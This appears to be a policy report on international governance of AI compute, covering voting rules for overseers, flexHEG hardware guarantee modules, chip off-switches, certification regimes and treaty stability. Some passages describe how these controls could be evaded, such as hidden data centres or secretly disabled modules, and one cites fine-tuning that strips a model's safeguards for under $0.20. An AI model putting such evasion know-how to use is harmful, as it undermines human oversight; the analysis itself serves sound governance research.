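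Under the EU procedure, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, had two months to object, and silence counted as consent. The Commission then published the regulation on 14 November, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* records. The member states had already endorsed the additions, so the short deadline was not the only reason the regulation went through.

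Separate national controls created a loophole. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that more than half of EU members have controls beyond the common list. Because goods move freely within the EU, an exporter could send a product from a country that controls it to one that does not, and ship it abroad from there. The veto thus led to the forum-shopping that a common list is meant to prevent.

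The freedom that let members bypass Russia's veto also left smaller countries more exposed to the United States. WorldECR describes how, in October 2023, the United States extended its controls to two older generations of ASML's machines without Dutch consent.

Norman's essay on security describes a similar pattern inside organisations. If safety rules get in the way of work, the most dedicated employees defeat them, for instance by propping open a locked door. A government that believes a chip rule is urgent will probably work around a slow treaty in the same way. The protection a veto gives therefore depends on what its holder can stop. Wassenaar vetoes could stop a common list but not national controls. If chips accepted new rules only with every major power's signature, a single refusal would be much harder to get round.

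### Rules for different decisions

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, recommend a method from engineering. Engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, work out the consequences, and add backups where a failure would be catastrophic. A Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems for this reason, but it does not need three of everything. Applying the method to compute oversight means asking, for each decision, what happens if the bodies cannot agree and whether anyone can repair the damage later.

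The table suggests rules for five bodies. The exact numbers are illustrative.

| Decision | If the bodies cannot agree | Error to fear most | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown of a training run | The run continues | Blocking a justified shutdown | Any one body can order a 14-day pause; three must approve an extension |
| New restriction on owning or using chips | The old rules continue | Depends on the restriction | Three approvals, or four if the restriction would be hard to reverse |
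| Access to information | The overseers remain ignorant | Blocking a justified request | Any one body can demand it, but must keep it confidential |
| Lasting sanction, such as a permanent loss of chip supply | The company keeps its chips | Approving an abusive sanction | Four approvals after a hearing |

Letting any one body order a 14-day pause, but requiring two more to extend it, avoids much of the trade-off between speed and protection from abuse. If each body independently errs 10 per cent of the time, as assumed earlier, the chance that no body orders a justified pause is only 0.001 per cent. The chance that at least one orders an abusive pause is 41 per cent, but the chance that an abusive pause is ordered and then extended is only about 0.9 per cent. A body that has paused a run once should need a second body's support to pause it again, because a captured body could otherwise keep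 renewing the pause every fortnight.

The first step could be this easy because a developer can usually resume a training run from a saved copy. Switching off a model that people already use, as happened with Fable 5, does more damage, so two approvals might be a better minimum.

New restrictions are harder to classify. A requirement to report the size of a cluster is easy to repeal, and a majority of three gives equal protection against both errors. A ban on selling chips to a whole country may lead it to build its own chip industry, which a later repeal would not undo, so four approvals make more sense. An expiry date would force the bodies to review a restriction, but it would give opponents another chance to block it. A restriction that can be adopted with three approvals should need only three to be renewed.

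Letting each body request information on its own is less dangerous, because an unnecessary request takes up some staff time and risks leaking a company's secrets but doesn't stop the company's work. Requiring several bodies to approve each request would also undermine their independence, because a captured majority could keep an honest minority from seeing the evidence. Confidentiality rules and a limit on repeated requests would address most of the companies' legitimate concerns.

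Lasting sanctions call for a high k because, if a pause is already in force, the public remains protected while the bodies deliberate. Unanimity would go too far because it would let an accused company's home government protect the company indefinitely, much as Russia can prevent its own expulsion from Wassenaar. A treaty could exclude that government from the vote and require three of the remaining four bodies to approve. By the same arithmetic, the four bodies would approve an abusive sanction about 0.4 per cent of the time and block a justified one about 5 per cent of the time.

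Some decisions to permit an activity also need a high k. Bunn notes that nobody in the United States may handle nuclear weapons alone, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule. Restarting a training run that the overseers have stopped as potentially catastrophic is comparable, since a mistaken restart could be irreversible. A sensible rule would require approval from four of five bodies and treat silence as refusal. If the overseers have paused a run only because of missing paperwork, silence should count as consent, so that an understaffed office cannot keep the run paused by not answering.

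## Can shared control be built into AI chips?

Some researchers propose AI chips that would themselves check for enough valid signatures before accepting new rules, so that no agency could ignore the result of a vote. The most detailed design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a tamper-resistant module that would verify what an AI chip has done or enforce rules on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how governments could share control of these modules so that none could change the rules alone. Nobody has built the complete module yet.

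### The module

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two main parts. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the first part, a small computer called the guarantee processor. The second is a sealed enclosure around both the chip and the processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the module's secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

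The guarantee processor can sign a statement about the chip's work without revealing the work. For example, a developer could prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations while keeping the exact number and the training data secret.

When many chips work together, they must avoid counting the same operations twice. In an example from Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added its own 2,000 again, it would report 5,000. Each chip would therefore keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. For a million chips, this log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange.

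Developers could in theory prove such claims with mathematics instead of new hardware. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes these proofs as still far too expensive for AI.

### How governments would change the rules

The system relies on digital signatures. Each approver, which would be a major state or group of states, holds a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, the manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys in each guarantee processor during assembly. The rules then change as follows:

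1. The approvers agree on new rules, which engineers write as software for the guarantee processor. Every approver signs the software.
2. The owner of the chip installs it. The processor checks the signatures against its stored keys and accepts the update only if none is missing.
3. The update expires after a fixed period, for example three months. If the owner has not installed a valid replacement by then, the processor locks the chip.
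4. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, a majority of them can sign an extension of the current version.

Requiring unanimity prevents one government, or a company that has captured it, from turning the rules against its opponents. But it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide when to add a restriction. Suppose three governments would restrict very large training runs if they thought the chance of catastrophe was above 1, 5 and 20 per cent respectively. The restriction can't be added until the third government thinks the chance is above 20 per cent. Once it is in force, the most cautious government can refuse to relax it. The initial rules therefore matter a great deal, because any one approver can block a change in either direction.

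An update could also change the list of approvers. But if every approver must sign, the others could not expel one without its own signature. The Wassenaar Arrangement has this problem with Russia.

The expiry date exists because owners might otherwise never install stricter rules. But it also gives a reluctant approver a powerful threat, since refusing to sign could eventually lock every chip. This threat would be especially dangerous if the approver had secretly found a way to disable the modules on its own chips, because those chips would keep working while its rivals' stopped.

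Expiry also limits how fast new rules can take effect. If versions last three months, an owner who has just installed one can ignore its replacement for nearly three months, which is too slow for an emergency pause. Shorter periods would allow a faster response but make more work for owners and require the approvers to agree more often.

The extension stops a single approver from using a refusal to make demands of the others, but it is hard to decide how many signatures it should need. If one were enough, a government could publicly sign stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed. If an extension needed four of five signatures, two governments could block it and threaten to lock all the chips. Even a simple majority is risky with three approvers, because two could refuse together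 and make demands of the third.

Aarne and Petrie suggest partial remedies. Chips could prove which version they were running, although a government might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Each approver's private key could sit inside a guarantee processor that numbered every signature and would not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of this to further research.

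### Votes instead of vetoes

The modules could also apply a k-of-n rule, so that a large majority could overrule a single government. Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different changes. For example, replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures.

Some states could have more votes than others, and a few large companies might bargain for votes of their own. If there are 20 votes and a change needs 14, a state with seven can block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking share as n − k, the total votes minus the votes needed, but that is six here, which is one too few.) The others could outvote a state with fewer than seven, and might slow down a type of chip that it mainly uses to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. These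 states might accept voting without a veto if none could predict which of them would pull ahead in AI, since a supermajority could restrain the one that did.

A valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key. If a president controls the American key, anyone who captures the presidency also controls the key, so sharing keys among countries does not divide power within them. A country could split its votes among bodies such as a ministry, a court and a legislature, but Aarne and Petrie think governments would have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

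### Computation that nobody can forbid

Votes and vetoes don't protect ordinary users if all the approvers agree on an abusive rule. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. When a version expired, the chip would fall back on the baseline instead of locking. The baseline might permit any computation on a small cluster, perhaps one no more powerful than people could build from consumer chips. It might also permanently permit the use of models that the authorities had once confirmed safe.

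A baseline would make an update's expiry less damaging, which would weaken the threat to withhold a signature. It might also make states more willing to accept votes instead of vetoes. But a state limited to the baseline could not do leading AI research, so major states might still refuse.

The main drawback of permanent permissions is that nobody can correct them. If the baseline software had a security flaw, the approvers could not force owners to install a fix. Small computations can also do harm. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Almost any baseline generous enough to protect ordinary users would permit such training.

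David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG, originally also wanted to limit what future rules could contain, so that, for instance, no update could make chips report their owners' activities to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define "reporting" or "backdoor" precisely enough for a processor to detect it, and get the software that enforces the definition almost perfect at the first attempt.

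A simpler safeguard is to allow the rules to be loosened but never tightened. Governments could do this by making updates optional, since owners would then install only those that gave them more freedom. This would suit a system that began with very strict rules after a serious accident, but it would prevent the approvers from tightening the rules in response to a danger they discovered later.

### Verify or enforce?

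Governments could use the modules only to check compliance, or also to block computations that break the rules.

| | Verification only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|
| **What the module does** | Signs statements about the chip's work | Blocks forbidden work |
| **What the enclosure must do** | Show that someone has tampered with it | Disable the chip before a tamperer can use it |
| **What follows a breach** | Other states retaliate | A breach requires defeating the module |
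| **How a state can leave** | At once, by refusing to verify | Gradually, by making chips without the module |
| **Main danger** | The agreement collapses suddenly and a race begins | One state frees its own chips while its rivals' remain bound |

Verification is less open to abuse, because owners know what they are being asked to prove and can refuse. Overseers would also no longer have to rely on developers' claims about what their chips were computing. Regulators in several countries could each demand a signed record and draw their own conclusions, although they would all depend on the same kind of module, and any flaws in it would affect them all.

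Rules enforced by a chip offer more protection against a government that suddenly abandons its promises, but they can cover only what the chip can detect. A chip searching for flaws in software performs much the same calculations whether its user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect that some information would have to go to human inspectors and early versions would need occasional physical checks.

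Chips could also be made to need an operating licence to keep running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central authority that issues these licences, each good for a limited amount of computation. Whoever controlled that authority could stop any chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead suggests that chips start a very large training run only after every party has approved it, which it calls "akin to distributing a veto".

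Aarne and Petrie also consider licences that any one of several major states could sign. A chip would then stop only if all of them refused to sign, so no single government could switch off a foreign critic's chips. But one lenient government could keep a dangerous cluster running.

### Would rivals keep the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival blocs to explore when an agreement would last. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning an unrestrained race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. P is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. W is the chance that the first bloc to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe.

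On average, cheating first is worth U × (1 − P) × W. A bloc that expects its rival to comply therefore does better by complying too if

U × (1 − P) × W < 1.

With U = 1.5 and P = 0.1, W must be below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, so cheating is worthwhile only if it gives the cheater at least about a three-in-four chance of winning. The table shows the limit on W for other values.

| Value of winning (U) | P = 10% | P = 20% | P = 40% |
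|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.83 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Since W cannot exceed 1, compliance is better for every W when P is above 1 − 1/U. For U = 1.5, that means a chance of catastrophe above one in three. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from their inequality. The error matters if winning is very valuable. With U = 3, their formula implies that the agreement is stable whenever P is above a third, but the table shows that at P = 40 per cent a bloc would still gain by cheating if W were above 0.56.

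They support the figure of 10 per cent for P with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. They argue that the risk would be higher without international coordination. Their figure for U is closer to a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. If governments thought winning was worth three times as much as the agreement, then at P = 10 or 20 per cent they would cheat with only an even chance of victory.

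Treating defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe also overstates the agreement's stability. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on W would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

The condition also assumes that each bloc trusts the other to comply. If the two would have equal chances when both cheat at once, then with U = 1.5, P = 0.1 and W = 0.6, a bloc does better to comply as long as it puts the chance of its rival cheating below about 58 per cent. If W rises to 0.7, that figure drops to about 17 per cent, so a modest suspicion can break an agreement that satisfies Aarne and Petrie's condition.

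W depends largely on how soon the other side can respond. If governments only verify, a bloc that detects cheating can resume its work immediately, which keeps W close to 0.5. If the modules enforce rules, the honest bloc may first have to find a way to free its own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could give one side a decisive advantage, which they did not consider plausible in 2025.

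A bloc with a large lead might never join the agreement. If it had an 80 per cent chance of winning the race and U were 1.5, it would prefer the agreement only if it put P above about 17 per cent. Its rival could try to persuade it with concessions, such as a greater share of the benefits.

### What exists in 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated flexHEG verification and hardware off-switches as needing more research and development. He classed joint control of training runs by several signatories as speculative and found no prototype. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) likewise describes hardware enforcement as existing mostly in policy proposals, and it tests its own method for slowing chips only in simulation. Some of the components needed for shared control are more developed.

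| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed software | Nvidia's H100 has built-in keys and checks its firmware when it starts. | Protection against an owner who attacks the chip physically |
| Guarantee processor | Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, and open-source security chips that engineers could adapt. | A processor that sees and can control all of the chip's work |
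| Enclosure | IBM and Private Machines sell devices with the highest American security rating for tamper resistance. | A version that fits large AI chips and lets their heat escape |
| Shared control | Petrie and Aarne published a short program that counts valid signatures. | A working system on AI chips, and governments willing to sign |

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for wide use by 2027, so that companies could include them in data centres planned for completion before 2030. They estimated that an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, and that companies could deploy it within two to four years if it proved easy to fit to existing hardware. Building the module into new chips would be more secure but slower. They estimated that these chips would replace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer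 began serious work on them, or between mid-2030 and late 2034 if a leading manufacturer started in December 2026.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a different design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. In Ansari's design, each block would stop part of the chip from working unless the block received regular authorisation. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, but each block would have less room for its own defences. This design could also require authorisation from several parties, and it would also need new chips.

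Simpler checks could be available sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording digital fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster. The system is still a concept but would use existing components, such as devices that split the signal in an optical cable. It could not enforce rules, but rivals could use it without agreeing on a processor they all trust.

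None of these methods controls a chip that overseers do not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focused more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. The paper cites Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide but had located only 15 per cent of them in its survey of large data centres. The other chips would remain outside the shared rules until they became obsolete, unless governments found them and fitted them with modules.

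### Who would make and inspect the module?

Rivals might not trust each other's hardware. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. A hidden flaw in a guarantee processor could make the governments' signatures meaningless. Ansari considers states a more serious threat when they insert a backdoor during design or manufacturing than when they physically attack individual chips, because a backdoor could affect an entire production run.

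One solution is for experts from every bloc to develop an open design together, justifying each choice to the others. If the blocs cannot cooperate that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every AI chip would contain both processors and lock if their results differed. Neither bloc could then secretly relax the rules, but either could build in a fault that locked its rival's chips. With three processors, two could outvote a faulty one. Aarne and Petrie expect the duplication to raise costs somewhat, perhaps from 5 to 10 per cent of the price of a chip.

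They would also put representatives of each major bloc in the factories, and have someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to about 10 per cent for 100 devices and 0.1 per cent for a single device. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a plan to train a large forbidden model, which would need many compromised chips, but a poor one against the theft of a finished model, which might need only one.

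Distributing the chips at random would help too, because a conspirator who had corrupted a batch could not arrange to buy all of it. Aarne and Petrie also propose giving independent security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack. These people outside governments and chip companies would have no vote, but their testing would be a useful check.

### If one state controls production

Shared keys protect the owners of existing chips. Without them, a state that dominated production could build in an off-switch that it alone controlled and use it against foreign customers years after the sale. The state would lose that power if the chips accepted only jointly signed rules and inspectors had confirmed that they contained no other switch.

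But shared keys cannot guarantee delivery of the next generation of chips. A government could obey every shared rule and still cut off a rival's supply by refusing export licences. The rival's existing chips would keep working, but Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that an older generation stops being useful for leading AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. Shared keys would therefore give the rival a few years to negotiate or find another supplier.

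The producing state could also leave the agreement by making new chips without the module. Other governments would probably have time to react, since the state would need to replace a large stock of chips. They would be in a much stronger position if the state depended on them for parts or machines. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could divide the supply chain so that no bloc could produce advanced chips alone.

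Control over AI chip production is already partly divided, so Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea could interrupt production if the United States abandoned a shared agreement. But the United States could use its own export rules to press those countries' companies to continue.

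## Would nested regulators or one international body do better?

Even if governments shared control of the modules on AI chips, somebody would still have to decide which countries may receive new chips and check how companies use them. Many authorities now do this, each under its own law, with loosely overlapping responsibilities and nobody above them. In a nested arrangement, national regulators would oversee companies and an international body would oversee the regulators. In a centralised one, the international body would oversee companies directly.

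A single international body has had prominent supporters. In 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, should have its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites (Klein and Patrick 2024). LawAI's *International AI Institutions* sorts the many other proposals into seven models.

### What earlier treaties suggest

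Apart from their points about lobbying, Cihon and colleagues drew most of their arguments about centralisation from the history of trade, climate and labour agreements. A central body tends to have more influence, even over other organisations. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Without a central authority, treaties can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

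Cihon and colleagues count the WTO's influence over other treaties in favour of centralisation. But such influence is also a reason to worry about capture, because a captured central body could deter other bodies from acting without giving them orders.

A single body is also easier to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings and reports, and poorer countries struggle to keep up with them. AI governance is fragmenting in the same way. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI, while a hundred other countries had joined none.

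The main historical argument against central bodies is that they take a long time to set up. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol for three years and then waited eight more for it to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut. Each percentage point took almost eight times as long, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the later talks also produced the WTO and the TRIPS agreement. If talks on AI compute began in January 2027 and took as long as the Uruguay Round, they would end in August 2034.

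Developers will have replaced their chips several times by the time governments agree on rules for compute. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading AI companies can already alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can write rules.

Central bodies can also be hard to reform, as the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s. An ineffective AI body might block better efforts, because governments could point to it as proof that they had dealt with the problem. Cihon and colleagues call this "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggest keeping a central body adaptable through expiry dates, regular renegotiation and separate modules.

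Few treaties are both widely adopted and demanding. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate kept its legal obligations few so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. This tradeoff may be less of a problem for AI compute because few countries make advanced chips. An agreement among a handful of suppliers could be demanding and still affect almost everyone.

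Separate bodies sometimes merge without a plan. The 1947 tariff agreement and many smaller trade deals eventually became the WTO, but this took decades. Cihon and colleagues therefore proposed monitoring whether AI bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps on their own initiative. The record on filling gaps is poor for compute, where the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy stayed open for four years.

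### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out a nested design modelled partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and other governments then decide whether to let those airlines land. An International AI Organization would work similarly:

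1. The organisation sets minimum standards for AI in cooperation with companies and national regulators.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and licenses companies under it.
3. The organisation checks both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and certifies the country if they are good enough.
4. Members refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting AI chips to them.

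In one version, countries would license every training run above 10²⁴ operations, every company that trains models on a large scale, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips. The threshold for training runs is a tenth of the European one, and 10,000 H100s would reach it in about three days. Data centres could not rent chips to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who trained advanced models.

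These rules would have covered the Malaysian data centre that rented 2,000 H100s to a developer in Beijing. Malaysia would have had to license the site, and the owner could have rented to the developer only if the developer had a licence. If Malaysia had ignored the arrangement, it would have risked losing its certificate and, as a result, its supply of chips and its foreign customers for AI products.

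Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, to stop governments from leaving it to one another. A country that kept trading with offenders would lose its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. They cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely than others to have their intended economic and social effects.

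The drawback is that one member's departure might lead others to leave. Suppose four members' markets account for 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of world sales of AI products, and each member obeys the rules only while the others' markets total at least 40 per cent. If only one of the two smallest members leaves, the rest stay. But if the member with 25 per cent leaves, the largest member's partners total only 35 per cent, so it leaves too, and the last two then have little reason to stay. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of one key country could have this effect.

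Withdrawing a certificate would also be a harsh response to one badly run data centre, because it would punish every company in the country. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has a grey list and a black list of countries with weak controls. A similar warning stage would give a government time to fix its rules before its companies lost their supply of chips.

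### Who inspects the leading countries?

Developers and their home governments do not want international inspectors to learn how the developers train their best models. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspections of companies to national regulators. The international organisation would monitor companies directly only when a government asked it to, which would mainly help countries that could not afford a capable regulator of their own.

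This would protect trade secrets, but it would put independent inspectors where they matter least. The United States and China would inspect their own developers, while outsiders checked small data centres in poor countries. Trager and colleagues themselves quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, as saying that people might trust a lift less if the sign said the building's owner had inspected it.

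The United States may also lack a strong regulator to certify. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the AI industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on one modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision and is funded largely by their fees. An AI regulator funded by the companies it oversees might have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. An international organisation could refuse to certify it, but would then have to exclude the country that dominates the supply of AI chips.

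### An agency with a chip ban behind it

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* draws on nuclear regulation to propose an International AI Agency that would set safeguards and monitor companies and their largest data centres. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly allows exports of nuclear material only to countries that comply with the IAEA's safeguards.

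Belfield's agency would examine companies more closely than the organisation Trager and colleagues describe would, though he calls the difference a matter of degree. It would start by comparing companies' published policies with what they do, then monitor chips remotely, and perhaps eventually send inspectors. He expects this to take a long time. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but agreed its model for inspections only in the early 1970s.

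The threat to withhold chips is strong because chips become outdated quickly, so a country can't protect itself for long by stockpiling them. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take part for a ban to work. Belfield notes that each of the goods controlled under the main nuclear export agreement has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. These countries would also have a motive to cooperate, since a "compute haven" with lax rules could undercut their own industries.

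Belfield concedes that a ban would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and that countries without access might resent it as many resent the nuclear treaty. It could also antagonise China, but he replies that China already faces export controls and that his agreement would at least give it a way to have them lifted.

### When one failure is too many

Some researchers want a central body because a single mistake could be catastrophic. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict dangerous research.

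Suppose ten countries could each host a catastrophic training run, and each national regulator has a 2 per cent chance per year of letting one through. If the regulators fail independently, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. A single international body as reliable as one national regulator would reduce this to 2 per cent. If the national regulators were nested under an international body that caught three-quarters of their failures in time, each country's chance would fall to 0.5 per cent and the overall chance to about 5 per cent.

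A single body overseeing ten countries would probably make more mistakes than a regulator overseeing one, but it could fail up to nine times as often without doing worse than ten separate regulators. This calculation leaves out abuse. A government that captured the body could use it against developers in all ten countries, and no independent regulator could protect them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and three co-authors, concedes that its proposed treaty would create some risk of authoritarian control, leak sensitive information and give up some of AI's benefits, but argues that racing to build superintelligence would be riskier. This is a judgement about two dangers that nobody can measure well. Someone who expects a failure to kill everyone will find even a 5 per cent chance of one a year intolerable, and will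 accept more risk of abuse than someone who expects a damaging but recoverable accident.

The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is also far from adoption. The 2025 paper judged that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist.

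*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) offers a compromise between nested regulators and a single international body. Under its proposed treaty, a network of national AI safety institutes would share the power to pause development above a compute threshold if the risks were unacceptable. The voting rule would matter a great deal, because requiring unanimity would let the developer's home country veto a pause.

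### Decisions, inspections and appeals

| | Loose overlap | Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Agency and chip ban (Belfield) | Single body (Scher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides the rules** | Each government | The international organisation sets minimum standards, and countries write them into law | The agency sets safeguards, and the chip suppliers agree on the ban | The parties to the treaty |
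| **Who inspects companies** | National regulators, where they exist | National regulators, or the organisation at their request | National regulators and, in time, the agency | The international body |
| **Who can be cut off** | Any buyer who fails to get an export licence | Whole countries, from chips and from members' markets | Whole countries, from large quantities of advanced chips | Any developer that breaks the ban |
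| **Who could hear an appeal** | National courts | National courts for companies; countries would need a new tribunal | The same | A new tribunal for both |

Appeals matter in the nested designs because the penalty falls on people who did nothing wrong. If a country lost its certificate, a university there could win every case in the country's courts and still have no chips. A tribunal could restore its access only if it could overrule both the body that withdrew the certificate and the governments that supply the chips.

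### A hidden centre

In both nested designs, an international body decides whether a country meets the standards, but the chips come from five countries. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for exports, so a supplier government could still refuse to export chips to a certified country for its own reasons.

Certification would then add a second possible refusal without removing the first. Suppose the international body and the US Commerce Department each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a harmless country and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. Requiring both to approve would cut the chance of approving a dangerous country from 10 per cent, with the department alone, to 1 per cent. It would also raise the chance of refusing a harmless country from 10 to 19 per cent. The design therefore protects well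 against lax oversight but makes abusive refusals more likely.

The five suppliers don't have equal power, because American export rules cover many of the others' products and none of the others can overrule an American refusal. The June order took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). That order rested on export law, as a chip ban would, and no certificate would have kept the models running abroad.

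Votes on a board would not solve this. The IAEA reserves seats for the ten countries that its outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar to persuade the leading AI countries to join. That would give more formal power to countries that already have the chips. Trager and colleagues also describe the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic chambers. This arrangement protects better against capture by companies, but it could not force a government to issue an export licence.

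A duty to supply would help more. Members could promise to license chips for every certified country unless an independent panel agreed there was good reason to refuse. This would fit Belfield's plan for his agency to promote access to AI as well as contain its dangers.

Even then, a powerful supplier might disable the panel. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost the ability to hear new cases because the United States had blocked appointments to it. Letting panel members stay in office until they are replaced would at least prevent a supplier from disabling the panel in that way.

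### Rivals who expect each other to cheat

Many sceptics think all of these designs misunderstand the problem, because governments see advanced AI as a way to defeat their rivals. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours international arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat. In their view, American companies would mostly obey a treaty because the law would make them, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles.

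If they are right, adding more regulators would achieve little. Every regulator in China answers to the party, so a certifier that relied on Chinese inspectors could be trusting people with orders to deceive it. This is a serious objection to letting leading countries inspect themselves, but a weaker one to an agreement that allows foreign inspectors, who don't need to assume good faith. China also has reasons to distrust the United States, which has repeatedly changed its chip rules without China's consent.

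Proponents of nested designs already accept some of the sceptics' argument. Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. They note that the permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but have more divergent interests in AI. Belfield thinks the agency he proposes would more likely consist of American allies without China, which has since founded a rival organisation, WAICO.

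These exclusions make an agreement easier to reach but leave much of what the sceptics fear outside it. They may also be hard to maintain, because civilians and soldiers can use the same model. Chesterman's example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its Claude models.

Some historical evidence suggests that rivals can limit an arms race without trusting each other. The Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory, but in the early 1970s it agreed to arms limits that each side could check with satellites, seismographs and spies. For AI, this approach would work better for limiting the size of data centres than for limiting training, which satellites cannot detect.

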